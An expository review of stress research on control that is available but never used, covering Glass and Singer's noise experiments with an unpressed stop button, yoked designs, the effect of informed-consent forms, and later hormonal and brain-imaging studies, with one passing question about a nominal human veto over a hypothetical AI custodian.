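# Stress relief from control that is available but never used

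## Control that is available, used, or only believed in

Since at least the 1950s, psychologists who study stress have asked how much of the harm from an unpleasant event comes from the event itself and how much from lacking control over it. They usually expose people or animals to something unpleasant in a laboratory, such as loud noise or electric shock, and give some of them a way to stop it. Those who can stop it often fare better, though there are well-known exceptions. A smaller group of experiments has found that people who have a way to stop it but never use it can also fare better than people who have none, which is harder to explain.

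Klein, Faraday and colleagues (2004), in *Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress on Eating, Frustration, and Cardiovascular Responses*, exposed healthy adults to 25 minutes of intermittent noise and told some of them that a button beside the chair would end it. The button worked, but none of the 20 people who knew about it pressed it. They heard the same noise as a group who had not been told about the button, so the two groups differed only in their instructions. The groups performed alike on mental tasks during the noise, but after it stopped, the people who had known about the button had lower blood pressure and a slower heart rate than the others.

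### Available, exercised, perceived and actual control

The word "control" is too broad to explain a result like this one. In *A Guide to Constructs of Control*, Skinner (1996) analysed more than 100 terms for control and separated objective control (what a person can bring about) from subjective control (what the person believes they can bring about) and from the experience of exerting control. Building researchers, who want to know whether office workers can adjust the heat, often use Paciuk's 1990 scheme, which *Personal control over indoor climate in office buildings in a Mediterranean climate* (Al-Atrash, Hellwig and Wagner, 2018) describes as having three levels: available, exercised and perceived control.

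A person has available control when they have a means of stopping or changing an unpleasant event, whether or not they use it. Exercised control is control that the person uses. Perceived control is the person's belief that they could stop or change the event. Actual control means that the means, such as a device or a right, would work if somebody tried it. A button wired to nothing is a sham control, because it gives no actual control.

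Actual control has an exact definition, which Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, worked out for experiments on animals. Take a response R and an outcome O. A subject controls O by means of R if and only if

P(O | R) ≠ P(O | not R)

A subject has control over an outcome when the chance of the outcome depends on whether the subject makes a particular response. With a working stop button, a noise ends if the subject presses the button and continues otherwise. With a sham button, the noise is equally likely to end whether or not the subject presses it. Control can also be partial, as when an outcome follows half of all responses but also occurs on a fifth of the occasions without a response.

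The definition covers what a subject can refrain from doing as well as what it can do, and it does not require the response ever to occur. So a person who never presses a working button has control the whole time, but cannot confirm this without pressing it. If one person has a working button and another has a sham one, both are told the same thing, and neither presses, their experiences will be identical. Any benefit from the button must therefore come through belief, which rests on what an experimenter (or an employer, or a government) has told them.

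In *This Week's Citation Classic*, a short commentary on his own earlier review, the psychologist James Averill (1983) mentions the nervous passenger who becomes carefree when driving. The driver's control is real and constantly used.

Office workers often have real control that they don't use. Al-Atrash and colleagues surveyed 119 people in three office buildings in Amman, Jordan, over four seasons. The reason people gave most often for leaving a window, blind or thermostat alone was that nothing needed changing. The questionnaire also let them answer that the adjustment would not have helped, that colleagues would object, or that management might not approve. Counting how often people open a window therefore doesn't show whether those who leave it alone are comfortable or feel deterred from using it.

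The standard example of a sham control in use is the dummy thermostat, a temperature knob connected to nothing, which heating technicians often propose when a building has indoor climate problems. Hellwig and Boerstra, two specialists in the field, warn that people who turn the knob will eventually find out that it has no effect, and may then lose trust in the building and its managers. A colleague who never touches the knob has the same sham control but goes on believing in it.

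Some of the Amman workers believed they had controls they did not have. In one building, only one of nine private offices had a door to a terrace, yet three of the occupants said they had such a door. Across all the kinds of control in the survey, people who made this mistake rated their control over the temperature at a median of 4 on a five-point scale, the same as people whose beliefs were correct. People who overlooked a control they did have gave a median of 3. These differences could easily be chance (p = 0.2), but they are what one would expect if the feeling of control follows belief more closely than it follows the controls actually in the room.

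### Averill's three kinds of control

Averill's earlier review, from 1973, instead classified control by what it consists of. Behavioural control is direct action on the environment, such as switching off a noise. Cognitive control is reducing uncertainty about an event, for example through a warning signal before a shock, or giving the event a meaning. Decisional control is a choice among courses of action, such as a patient's choice between two treatments. Averill attributed the paper's popularity largely to this scheme, which gave psychologists a simple way to sort the many things they had been calling control.

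Averill's commentary ten years later was more cautious than many of the people who cited the review. Averill wrote that further experiments had shown the kinds of control "are not substitutable, nor are their effects additive", and that one kind can strengthen, cancel or even reverse the effect of another, depending on the circumstances. For example, Weisenberg and colleagues (1985), in *Subject versus experimenter control in the reaction to pain*, recorded the largest pain reactions in people who had decisional control alone, meaning a choice without the power to act on it, and the smallest in people who had both decisional and behavioural control.

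An unused stop button could belong under any of the three headings in this scheme. It offers an action, which is behavioural control. Participants in the noise experiment were told that the choice whether to press it was entirely theirs, which is decisional control. And a noise they could end may feel different from one they must sit through, which is cognitive control. Since nobody pressed the button, the behavioural part did not change the noise. That leaves the choice and the altered meaning as possible explanations, and an experiment that only compares people with and without a button cannot show which of them produced the relief.

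Averill also argued that control can make stress worse. The best-known example was Joseph Brady and colleagues' study of ulcers in "executive monkeys", which had to keep working to avoid shock. Averill thought psychologists had given such findings too little attention because of a cultural bias, which Averill admitted to sharing, that personal control is a good thing. Averill granted that the benefits of illusory control "are sometimes dramatic", but complained that people in a hurry to apply the idea had overlooked the ambiguities and counterexamples.

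### Aftereffects, and the need for a yoked design

A stressor is an unpleasant event or condition that a person is exposed to. Collins, Baum and Singer, in *Aftereffects Associated with One or Two Stressors Across Conditions of Complete, Partial, or No Control*, define it as stimulation that threatens, or might threaten, an organism's ability to adapt. Much of the research on unused control measures a stressor's aftereffect, a loss of persistence or accuracy that appears after the stressor has ended. A person may do sums well during a noisy half hour and then, in silence, give up early on a puzzle or miss mistakes while proofreading.

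Some writers use "aftereffects" more widely. Klein and colleagues note that the term has covered any change in behaviour, bodily state or subjective feeling that a stressor causes and that lasts after the stressor ends, and that researchers now often call the bodily part "recovery". The lower blood pressure of the people with the button is an aftereffect in this wider sense but a separate finding in the narrower one. Aftereffects in the narrower sense, such as a drop in persistence, are well established. Cohen's 1980 review found them after noise, electric shock and "bureaucratic stress", and found that giving people more control or making the stressor more predictable reduced them. Cohen also found them after more demanding tasks, and concluded that they have many causes. A drop in persistence therefore does not prove that a lack of control was to blame.

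Testing whether control matters is hard because a person who uses a control also gets less of the stressor. An experiment by Collins and colleagues shows the difficulty. They had people do mental arithmetic during bursts of noise, accompanied in some conditions by a flashing strobe light. One group knew a sequence of keys that would stop a burst, and used it repeatedly. Afterwards this group worked on a persistence task for about 165 seconds, compared with 85 for people who could not stop the bursts, and caught about 60% of the errors in a proofreading task, compared with 49%.

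Those differences are large, but each successful key sequence also cut a burst short, and Collins and colleagues describe no step to equalise how much noise and light the groups received. Less noise alone might have produced the result. The experimenters had also told the people without control that some sequence of keys would work, when none did, so these people spent the session trying sequences that failed. They may have done poorly afterwards as much because of that failure as because of the noise.

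The standard remedy for unequal exposure is a yoked design, in which a person without control receives exactly the same stressor as a person with control. Maier and Seligman describe the version that made the design famous, which used three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group could turn off electric shocks by pressing a panel with the nose. Each dog in the yoked group received shocks of the same number, duration and pattern as a dog in the escape group, but its panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks. A day later, the experimenters put all the dogs in a box where they could end a shock by jumping a barrier. The escape group and the unshocked group readily learned to jump, but six of the eight yoked dogs never escaped. The shocks alone could not explain this difference, because the escape and yoked groups had received the same ones.

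The design has since become routine. A textbook illustration, Macmillan's *Health consequences of a loss of control*, shows it in rats. An "executive" rat can switch off a shock to the tail by turning a wheel, and a "subordinate" rat wired to the same current cannot. The subordinate is more likely to develop ulcers, while the executive is no more likely to develop them than a rat that receives no shocks. People had drawn the opposite lesson from Brady's executive monkeys.

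The results in humans are less clear. Meine, Schüler and colleagues (2020) tried to copy the animal design closely in *A Translational Paradigm to Study the Effects of Uncontrollable Stress in Humans*. In their first study, the people who could stop the stressor and their yoked partners hardly differed in mood or in later attempts to escape. In a revised version, the yoked partners felt more helpless. In a later test in that version, where everyone could escape a stressor they already knew, the yoked partners escaped less efficiently but were more active than the others, whereas helpless dogs had been passive. Mood worsened about equally in both groups.

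That second study also shows differences that yoking does not remove. The people with control had to work out for themselves how to end the stimulation, and they got it right only about 60% of the time. Using a control takes effort and skill, and it brings successes and failures that a yoked partner does not share. It also brings information, because someone who presses a button to stop a noise knows when the noise is about to stop. Some theorists attribute the whole benefit of control to this knowledge.

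Most of these difficulties disappear when nobody uses the control. The experimenter sets the noise schedule and everyone receives all of it, so participants don't need to be paired. Nobody gains practice, a sense of success, or advance notice of when a burst will end. *The effects of actual and potential stressor control on physiological and self-reported stress responses* (Carr, 1985) reports one experiment in which people had actual control over bursts of loud noise and another in which they had potential control but did not use it. Each experiment had a comparison group with no control that received the same pattern of noise and the same information about it. In both experiments, people with control showed fewer bodily signs of stress while they waited for the noise. Differences on the other measures, including self-reported stress, were not reliable.

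Studies of unused control depend on people choosing not to use it. If a few of them press the button, the researcher must either keep them in, so that exposure is no longer equal, or drop them, which leaves a group self-selected for tolerance of noise. Experimenters have therefore politely asked people not to press the button unless they really need to. This usually works, but it means the studies test the belief that one may use a control after being somewhat discouraged from using it.

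People outside laboratories hold many powers on similar terms, and they may one day hold a nominal veto over an AI custodian, meaning an AI system that provides for people and makes the decisions that govern their lives. Could that formal right to overrule it keep them well if they never used it, and would it matter whether it would work if they did?

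## The noise experiments with an unused button

Klein and colleagues borrowed their procedure from David Glass and Jerome Singer, two American psychologists who began studying the effects of city noise on people in the late 1960s. Glass, Singer and Friedman published two experiments in *Psychic Cost of Adaptation to an Environmental Stressor* (1969). The second experiment had the stop button that nobody pressed. Glass and Singer's book *Urban Stress* (1972) covered noise and social stressors, including the "bureaucratic stress" mentioned earlier. By 1973 they had run about two dozen laboratory and field experiments, which they summarized in a short paper in the *Proceedings of the International Congress on Noise as a Public Health Problem* (1973). The US Environmental Protection Agency compiled the volume from a meeting in Dubrovnik.

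### One session from start to finish

The noise was a tape of several recordings played at once. Glass and Singer list them in their EPA paper: two people speaking Spanish, one person speaking Armenian, a mimeograph (an office duplicating machine), a desk calculator and a typewriter. They wanted the tape to resemble the mix of sounds people hear in a city, and listeners could not tell one source from another.

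The experimenters played the tape over loudspeakers at up to 108 decibels (110 in the 1969 experiments), about as loud as a chainsaw is to the person holding it. For the soft condition, they played it at 56 decibels, a little below ordinary conversation. Each 10-decibel step is a tenfold change in sound intensity, so 108 decibels is about 160,000 times as intense as 56. A common rule of thumb is that a sound seems half as loud for every 10 decibels taken off it, which would make the soft tape seem nearly 40 times quieter.

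A session lasted 24 minutes, and most of it was silent. Klein and colleagues, who followed the original schedule, began with about a minute of silence and then played one burst a minute. Each burst lasted 3 to 21 seconds, averaging 9, and could come in any quarter of its minute. Participants could soon expect another burst but could not tell exactly when it would start or how long it would last. To make the noise predictable, Glass and Singer either played the bursts at regular intervals or gave a signal before each one.

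People worked on tasks during the noise, typically number comparison, in which they marked whether the two numbers in each pair were the same. Klein and colleagues also set arithmetic problems and comparisons of drawn cubes, and used a projector that showed a new slide every ten seconds, with 525 problems in all. Glass and Singer's tasks ranged from very dull to quite interesting, and in one experiment people drove a car simulator.

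After the noise stopped, the experimenters measured its aftereffects. They gave each participant piles of cards with line diagrams, and every card in a pile had the same diagram. The participant had to trace all the lines without lifting the pen or going over any line twice. In Klein and colleagues' version, the experimenter called time after 40 seconds, and the participant then decided whether to try another copy of the diagram or give up on it. The score was the number of copies a person tried.

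Some of the diagrams were impossible to trace, though they did not look impossible. Each pass through a junction uses two lines, one in and one out, so a junction where an odd number of lines meet must be where the tracing starts or ends. A diagram with more than two such junctions therefore cannot be traced. Leonhard Euler worked this out in the eighteenth century, but few participants are likely to have known it. Participants who kept taking copies of these diagrams could never succeed, and Glass and Singer treated the number of copies as a measure of tolerance for frustration. Klein and colleagues attribute the method to a 1961 study by Feather.

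The other main test was proofreading, in which the experimenters counted how many mistakes participants missed. Glass and Singer sometimes added a third test, in which the correct response competes with another that comes more readily. They found aftereffects on all three tests.

### Unpredictable noise and loud noise

The 34 college women in Experiment I heard the tape either loud or soft, on either a predictable or an unpredictable schedule. The experiment tested whether noise does more harm when people can't predict it, and whether predictability matters as much as loudness.

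In the typical results Glass and Singer give in their EPA paper, people who had heard loud, unpredictable noise gave up sooner on two insoluble diagrams than people who had heard predictable noise, loud or soft. Soft, unpredictable noise also left people less persistent than loud, predictable noise, which surprised the experimenters. They concluded that turning the tape down from 108 to 56 decibels helped less than any of several changes in what people knew or believed about the noise. They found the effect of predictability with male and female students, with middle-aged office workers and in different laboratories.

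Loudness may still matter outside the laboratory. The same paper describes a study of children in high-rise apartments near New York traffic, where the noise fell from about 75 decibels on the 8th floor to about 55 on the 32nd. Children in noisier apartments were worse at telling speech sounds apart (a correlation of about 0.45), and the link was stronger among children who had lived there longer. Families on low and high floors may differ in other ways, so the correlation does not prove that noise was the cause. But these children had lived with the noise for much longer than the 24 minutes used in the laboratory, and the laboratory results on timing may not apply to such long exposures.

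### The button

In Experiment II, Glass, Singer and Friedman played loud, unpredictable noise to all participants and gave half of them a button that would end it for the rest of the experiment. The experimenters told this group that they were free to press the button but should do so only if the noise became too much to bear, and made it clear that they would rather nobody did. The other half had no button. Vantress (1976) summarises this procedure in *The Effects of Control and Prediction of Aversive Stimuli*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Manitoba.

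One press of the button would have ended the noise for good, so participants could not briefly test it or use it to get a short rest. Pressing it would also have ended the part of the session that the experimenters wanted to study.

Nobody pressed the button, but in the quiet period that followed, the people who had it tried more copies of the insoluble diagrams and did better at proofreading than the people without one. According to Vantress, the 1969 experiments also showed that people found noise less unpleasant when they could control it. Glass and Singer called the group with the button the "Perceived Control" group, a fair name, since nobody tested whether the button worked.

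It is less clear how much of the harm the button prevented. In the abstract of the 1969 paper, the three psychologists wrote that control "substantially reduced" the aftereffects. By 1973 Glass and Singer were calling the aftereffects "minimal" among people with a switch. Both claims come from comparing people who had a button with people who heard the same noise without one. That comparison shows that the button helped, but showing that it removed the aftereffects altogether would also require finding that people with a button did as well as people who heard no noise.

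A follow-up by Mayhew in 1969, which Vantress also describes, included a group that sat in quiet. Some people heard unpredictable noise and others heard predictable noise, and Mayhew gave a button to some in each group. When the noise was unpredictable, people with a button missed fewer proofreading errors and kept at the puzzles longer than people without one. When it was predictable, the button made no difference, because people did about as well as the quiet group even without it. An unused control can therefore seem useless when people are coping well, even if it would help the same people in worse conditions.

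Glass and Singer also led some participants to believe that their own responses were preventing some of the noise. This produced the same kind of benefit as the unused button. But these participants were doing something that they thought worked, so they felt they were exerting control, whereas people with the button only knew that they could act.

### Work and arousal during the noise

Glass and Singer found almost all the effects of the noise after the tape stopped. While it played, people got used to the noise quickly, and after the first few bursts they usually worked as well as people in quiet. The table shows errors on a number comparison test split into two parts. Glass and Singer present these results as typical.

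| Condition | People | Average errors in part 1 | Fall in errors from part 1 to part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud noise (108 decibels) | 18 | 3.28 | 1.85 |
| Soft noise (56 decibels) | 20 | 3.30 | 1.48 |
| No noise | 10 | 2.80 | 0.20 |

People in noise made slightly more errors than the quiet group in part 1 but fewer in part 2, when the average was about 1.4 in loud noise and 2.6 in quiet. The quiet group had only ten people, so this probably doesn't mean that noise improves accuracy, but it does show that noise had no lasting effect on people's work while the noise was going on.

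Participants' bodies also adapted to the noise. Glass and Singer measured skin conductance, which is how easily a weak electric current passes through the skin. It rises when people sweat, so it is a rough sign of arousal. The first loud bursts produced bigger responses than the first soft ones, but responses shrank over the session in every group, by about the same amount and at about the same speed whether or not people could predict the bursts. Tension in the neck muscles and the narrowing of blood vessels in the fingers followed a similar course.

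The button made little difference to skin responses. Vantress, summarising several of Glass and Singer's studies, notes that these responses declined with repeated exposure whether or not people could stop the noise. People who could stop it reacted less, but only to the first few bursts. In a later experiment, published in 1973, Glass, Singer and colleagues found no adaptation with or without control, so this pattern was not reliable.

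Glass and Singer knew that noise disrupts two kinds of work. One is work that already takes most of a person's capacity, such as doing two tasks at once, where errors build up on the less important task. The other is work that needs constant attention, such as watching a set of dials or keeping a pointer on a moving target. The simple paperwork in most of the sessions was neither. A study of air traffic controllers or nurses on a busy ward might well find that performance suffers during the noise as well as after it, and might also find that a stop button helps during the noise.

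Glass, Singer and Friedman hinted in the title of their 1969 paper that the delayed harm comes from the "psychic cost" of adapting. Someone who works calmly through loud noise may use up effort they then lack for the puzzles. By 1973 Glass and Singer had largely given up this idea. Aftereffects occurred whether or not people adapted, and people who heard predictable noise adapted as well as those who heard unpredictable noise, but the two groups differed afterwards. Glass and Singer now thought the harm came from the accumulated exposure itself.

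Differences in noise exposure can't explain the button's effect, because people with and without the button heard the same noise. Glass and Singer suggested that people who cannot stop or predict a noise come to feel helpless and then try less hard at the next task. This is one of several competing theories of why an unused control might reduce stress.

### Weaknesses of the design

The first experiment was small. It had thirty-four women and four kinds of noise, so only eight or nine women heard each kind, or fewer if some sat in quiet. With nine people in each of two groups, an experimenter has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 1.4 standard deviations. Few effects in psychology are that large, since the average member of the better group would be ahead of about 92% of the other group. Small experiments that find a statistically significant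 difference therefore tend to exaggerate it, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. Glass and Singer found the benefit of control in several versions of the experiment, which makes it more credible, although most of this evidence comes from the same research group.

Another problem is that the experimenters asked the people with the button to put up with the noise if they could, but made no such request of the people without one. Everyone with the button complied, which may have affected how they behaved afterwards. A woman who has just sat through 24 minutes of noise that she could have ended may see herself as someone who doesn't give up easily. She may also feel that she is doing the experimenter a favour and want to go on being helpful. Either would lead her to take more copies of an unsolvable diagram, even if having control had not reduced her stress.

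An experimenter could check whether the request not to press the button itself helped people persist by asking people without a button to put up with the noise as a favour. If they also persisted longer at the puzzles, the request would explain some of the effect that Glass and Singer attributed to the button.

The unsolvable puzzles are an odd measure of harm, because someone who gives up on an impossible diagram after five copies has saved time and reached the right conclusion. Glass and Singer took a low score as a sign of little tolerance for frustration, but people may also stop because they are bored, are annoyed with the experimenter, or have correctly guessed that the diagram has no solution. Persistence is valuable in many real tasks, so a drop in it after noise is worth knowing about, but it's hard to tell from the score alone whether a person was worse off. Proofreading is easier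 to interpret, because missing an error is worse than finding it. The button improved both scores, which makes it less likely that the puzzle result is a quirk of the puzzles. But the same people did both tests in the same session, so a wish to please the experimenter could have raised both scores.

Both tests took place soon after the noise. In the version that Klein and colleagues ran, participants started the puzzles 13 minutes after the noise ended. They had at most 20 copies of each diagram and 40 seconds per copy, or about 13 minutes per diagram. An experiment like this can show that people are less persistent within the hour, but not whether the effect lasts until the next day or what would happen to people who heard such noise every day with a button they never used.

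The early experiments provide even less evidence about health. Glass and Singer looked for lasting changes in the skin and blood vessels but, according to Klein and colleagues, found no significant ones. Klein and colleagues suspected that those measures were too insensitive, so they recorded blood pressure and heart rate instead. In 1977 Glass, Singer and Pennebaker, in *Behavioral and Physiological Effects of Uncontrollable Environmental Events*, acknowledged that the evidence for aftereffects was mainly about performance and that they had paid little attention to physiology. The best-supported claim from this work is that people who believed they could stop the noise worked better soon afterwards, which is narrower than the claim that the belief protected them from stress.

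The comparison group also had some control, since the participants without a button could have left the room. Whether they thought of leaving, and whether they felt free to do it, would depend on how the experimenters had described the session. The psychologist Gardner later found that a consent form telling people they could leave made a great difference to the results.

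## Later noise studies and the effect of the consent form

In the 1970s, Gerald Gardner was running experiments on noise and task performance and wanted to reproduce the aftereffects that Glass and Singer had reported. The early experiments reproduced them, but two later ones did not.

Between the early and late experiments, the US government changed the rules for research on people. Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974, after a reporter revealed that government doctors had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades. The next year the federal health department required every institution that applied for its grants to set up a review board. If a board judged that a study carried some risk, the researchers had to describe the procedures and discomforts to participants beforehand, answer their questions, and make sure they understood that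 they could withdraw at any time without penalty. Gardner used informed consent in the two experiments that failed but not in the earlier ones.

Gardner then tested whether this was the reason. Two groups heard uncontrollable noise, but only one went through the consent procedure. The noise harmed later performance in the group without the procedure, and the procedure suppressed this harm in the other group.

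### The right to withdraw as an unused button

In the 1978 paper on these experiments, Gardner suggested that the form had given people a sense of control. It mentioned "subjects' ability to withdraw from the experiment without penalty", and also their freedom to choose an alternative to taking part. (American psychology students often have to serve in experiments for course credit, and departments must offer them something else to do.)

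On this reading, everyone who signs the consent form has something like the stop button, because the form tells them they may leave and the researcher has to let them go. They know a sure way to end the noise and can decide at each burst not to use it. But leaving is a less precise form of control than pressing a button, since it means giving up the whole session and may feel awkward.

If Gardner was right, experiments run under the consent rules have compared people who have two ways to stop the noise with people who have one. The measured difference would then be smaller than the difference between having some control and having none. A single written statement, which people may only have skimmed, would also be enough to have the same effect as the button.

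Gardner's last experiment cannot settle this, because the two groups differed in the whole consent procedure, not just in the sentence about withdrawing. A consent form also describes the procedure, and information can reduce aftereffects without any control. In *Information, choice, and reactions to stress*, Mills and Krantz (1979) used a cold pressor test, in which people hold a hand in painfully cold water. Participants who could end the test and choose which hand to use later did better on a task that required attention to detail. Those who received information about the test but no choice also did better. Participants given both did no better than those given only one. Gardner's participants may therefore have benefited from knowing about the noise in advance.

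Consent procedures can also change who takes part and how they behave. Around 1970 the psychologists Jerome Resnick and Thomas Schwartz asked people to make up sentences beginning with a pronoun of their choice, and said "good" or "OK" whenever someone chose "I" or "we". People who knew nothing about the purpose came to use those pronouns more, while people who knew the full procedure used them less, apparently because many of them suspected a trick or wanted to seem unaffected. More than half of the fully informed volunteers also failed to turn up, whereas all the uninformed ones came. People who stay away from a noise experiment after reading about the loud noise are probably those who would have coped worst, so their absence would make the noise look less harmful.

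### A working button after a consent form

All participants in Klein and colleagues' experiment gave informed consent before the noise began, as modern rules require. If a consent form already relieves stress by telling people they can quit, also telling some of them about a button that stops the noise should add little relief.

The researchers randomly assigned 62 adults to three groups. Twenty heard the noise and knew about the button, 21 heard the noise but were not told about the button, and 21 did the same tasks in quiet. All three groups had the button beside the chair. Nobody in the second or third group asked what it was for.

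The results on the insoluble puzzle differed by sex. Women who had heard the noise without knowing about the button gave up sooner than women who knew about it. The women who knew about the button tried about as many copies as women who had heard no noise, so for women the button seems to have removed the aftereffect entirely. This is slight evidence against the idea that people with a button persist longer only because they have agreed to do the experimenter a favour, since the women who heard no noise had not agreed to any favour and persisted about as long.

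Among men, by contrast, both noise groups persisted longer than the group that had sat in quiet, and knowing about the button made no difference. Klein and colleagues suggested that the noise may have made the men competitive, or that the men may have welcomed the puzzle as a distraction. But the researchers had not predicted this result, and each group contained only nine or ten men. Glass and Singer had also found aftereffects in both men and women, so this experiment is weak evidence that unused control helps only women.

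The evidence for Gardner's interpretation is mixed. The women's results show that a signed consent form does not always prevent aftereffects. When asked at the end whether they could have stopped the noise, everyone who had not been told about the button said they could not have signalled the experimenter to turn it off. The form had therefore not made them feel in control of the noise, though they may still have known that they could leave, which they were not asked about. The men's results fit Gardner's theory slightly better, since noise without a button did not make them less persistent, but the theory does not explain why it made them more persistent.

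#### Blood pressure and eating

The physical results are weaker than they first appear. Klein and colleagues measured blood pressure and heart rate every three minutes and compared them with each person's readings from before the session. They then compared people who knew about the button with people who had heard the noise without knowing about it. The differences in systolic pressure (the higher number in a blood pressure reading) and heart rate narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06 and p = 0.09). Diastolic pressure, the lower number, did not differ between the groups.

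People who knew about the button had lower blood pressure than people who heard no noise, and this was the clearest difference between groups. That is odd if the button works by protecting people from the effects of noise, because the quiet group had nothing to be protected from. Klein and colleagues thought that the people in quiet may have been bored, or may have kept expecting noise because they could see loudspeakers in the room. Alternatively, being offered a choice may be mildly calming even without noise, or the difference may be due to chance. Klein and colleagues reported no sign that noise without control raised blood pressure afterwards compared with quiet, so there was no clear harm to the circulation for the button to undo.

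During the 13 minutes after the noise, participants could eat from bowls of white chocolate, jelly beans, crisps, pretzels, cheese and popcorn, which the experimenters weighed before and after. Women who knew about the button ate about 155 kilocalories on average, compared with 328 among women who heard the noise without knowing about the button and 314 among women in quiet. With 11 women in each group and large differences between individuals, the differences between groups were not statistically significant either. Men ate about the same in all three groups.

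### Using the control

In many later experiments, people did use their control. Comparing these experiments with the button studies shows how much the belief in control might add when people also act on it, and some of the experiments are relevant to Gardner's theory.

Collins and colleagues obtained informed consent from everyone and still found aftereffects. As a group, the people who had heard noise or seen flashing light caught 53% of the proofreading errors, compared with 65% for people who had experienced neither. But this is a harsher test of Gardner's reading than the others, because the people without control kept trying key sequences that could not work, and the right to leave the room may not be much comfort to someone who is failing at a task.

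Collins and colleagues also tested partial control, which they thought was closer to everyday life. People in this group faced both noise and light but could stop only the noise. The table gives the averages for people who faced a stressor. The persistence figure for one stressor without control is derived from the other averages.

| Condition | Proofreading errors caught | Seconds on the persistence task |
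|---|---|---|
| One stressor, could stop it | 65.5% | 176 |
| Two stressors, could stop both | 53.6% | 153 |
| Two stressors, could stop only the noise | 46.7% | 120 |
| One stressor, could not stop it | 56.0% | about 103 |
| Two stressors, could stop neither | 41.9% | 67 |

People who could stop a single stressor caught as many errors as people who had faced none. Partial control seems to fall between full control and no control, but the statistics for that result are inconsistent. Collins and colleagues report the 5-point proofreading gap between partial control and no control as highly reliable (t = 9.72, where t compares a difference with the scatter in the scores), but a 12-point gap between one and two controllable stressors as borderline (t = 1.82). With groups of similar size, the smaller gap can hardly be the more reliable one. The gap in persistence was wider, at 120 seconds against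 67, but its statistics have a similar problem.

They also measured adrenaline in urine before and after the session. It rose more in people without control than in people with full or partial control. Among people without control, it rose more than three times as much in men as in women, but the sexes did not differ reliably among people with control. Klein and colleagues had found that control affected women's persistence more than men's, so neither sex consistently benefited more.

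In *Effects of Unpredictability and Uncontrollability in the Induction of Learned Helplessness*, a University of Manitoba master's thesis from the early 1980s, Sharron Koffman gave people a sham control that they did use. Koffman set students 30 pattern puzzles after secretly removing the correct answer from each one, then told them they were right half the time and wrong half the time, whatever they chose. In the groups with apparent control, a 90-decibel tone followed every "wrong" answer and never a "right" one. In the groups without it, the tone followed half of the "wrong" answers and half of the "right" ones. Each student in both kinds of group heard 15 tones.

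Students whose good answers seemed to keep the noise away rated their control at 3.3 on a five-point scale, compared with about 1.6 for the others. Afterwards they solved anagrams as well as students who had heard no noise, while students without apparent control did worse. So apparent control prevented the drop in performance even though it had no effect on the noise, at least for the hour or so that people believed in it. Koffman dropped only one student for being too suspicious.

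Koffman also had a group listen to the noise without solving puzzles, and they did as badly on the anagrams as the students without apparent control. Before the session, Koffman played all the students a sample of the tone and let them refuse to continue, and one did. This counts against the idea that a right to refuse is enough to prevent aftereffects. But a chance to refuse at the start is different from a right to stop partway through, which is the part of the consent form most like a button.

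#### How much control is best

Some studies suggest that more control is better. Sherrod, Hage and colleagues (1977), in *Effects of personal causation and perceived control*, gave people control over when a noise started, when it stopped, or both. The more control people had, the fewer errors they made on a task during the noise and the longer they persisted at another task afterwards. Glass and Singer had found hardly any effect during the noise, perhaps because their task needed less attention than Sherrod's.

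Mills and Krantz reached a different conclusion at a blood bank. They let some donors choose which arm to give blood from, gave others accurate information about the procedure, and gave a third group both. Either one alone reduced distress more than the two together. They concluded that moderate amounts of choice and information work best. Choosing an arm does not let a donor stop the procedure, though, so their result may apply more to choice than to the power to end something unpleasant.

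#### Hormones, and the loss of control

Breier and colleagues (1987), in *Controllable and uncontrollable stress in humans*, had the same 10 volunteers hear 100-decibel noise on two days, once with control over it and once without. After the uncontrollable noise, the volunteers felt more helpless, tense, anxious and depressed. Their blood contained more ACTH, a pituitary hormone that makes the adrenal glands release cortisol, and skin measurements showed more arousal. Testing the same people twice removes differences between people from the comparison, which helps in such a small study.

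Other researchers have found less evidence that control affects stress hormones. *The Relationship Between Perceived Control and Hypothalamic–Pituitary–Adrenal Axis Reactivity*, a 2021 paper on cortisol in young adults, describes the human evidence on uncontrollable stress as inconsistent, and some rodent experiments have found no link.

The results were clearer in monkeys. Hanson, Larson and Snowdon (1976), in *The effects of control over high intensity noise on plasma cortisol levels*, found that rhesus monkeys with control over loud noise had no more cortisol in their blood than monkeys that heard no noise. Cortisol was raised in monkeys that had never had control and in monkeys that had lost it. The monkeys that lost control also became more aggressive, while those that never had it spent less time in contact with others.

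This matters for any right that people hold but do not use, because somebody may take it away. The monkeys had been using their control, so they would have noticed its loss at once. A person who never presses a button might not notice that it had been disconnected, and would then have no reason to feel worse until they tried the button or heard about the change.

In 1992 Topf tested 105 women with recorded hospital noise and found that personal control over the noise did not improve their sleep. Noise can wake people whatever they believe about it, and a sleeping person cannot be reassured by having a switch. The result does not contradict the findings on puzzles and proofreading, but it suggests that believing one can stop a noise may not help much when the noise does its harm directly.

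### Cohen's review and more recent experiments

Cohen's 1980 review found that more control reduces aftereffects, and that similar aftereffects appear in studies of people exposed to stressors in ordinary life. It also found that people tend to be less sensitive to others after a stressor ends, an effect the puzzle experiments could not have detected. The proposed theories include psychic cost, learned helplessness and arousal, and Cohen thought some had better support than others.

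Cohen's verdict covers control in general, and few later experiments tested control that nobody used. Apart from Klein and colleagues' study, Carr's second experiment comes closest. Carr matched the people with and without potential control on age, sex, two personality traits, desire for control and usual way of coping, so the groups were unusually alike. Carr found a benefit while people waited for the noise, whereas Klein and colleagues found one after the noise had ended. These could be two parts of the same effect, but neither experiment confirms the other.

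Recent laboratory work has mostly returned to control that people actually use. In *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas* (2021), a yoked brain-imaging experiment, one group could stop a combination of shock and sound by pressing a button to turn a virtual wheel. They showed weaker responses than their yoked partners in the anterior insula and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, two brain regions involved in anxiety.

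*Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions* (2025) separated people's actual control from their perceived control. The experiment used a version of a task developed by Meine and colleagues, with electric shocks and bursts of white noise. People with control had to learn which arrow key went with each of three shapes, and pressing the right key ended the stimulation. The way a person's sense of control developed over the session predicted their emotional reaction, even after allowing for whether they really had control. That supports the view that belief in control matters more than control itself. But these people formed their beliefs by pressing keys and noticing what happened, whereas someone who never uses a button has to rely on what the experimenter says it does.

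## Shock and pain experiments, and why an unused control might help

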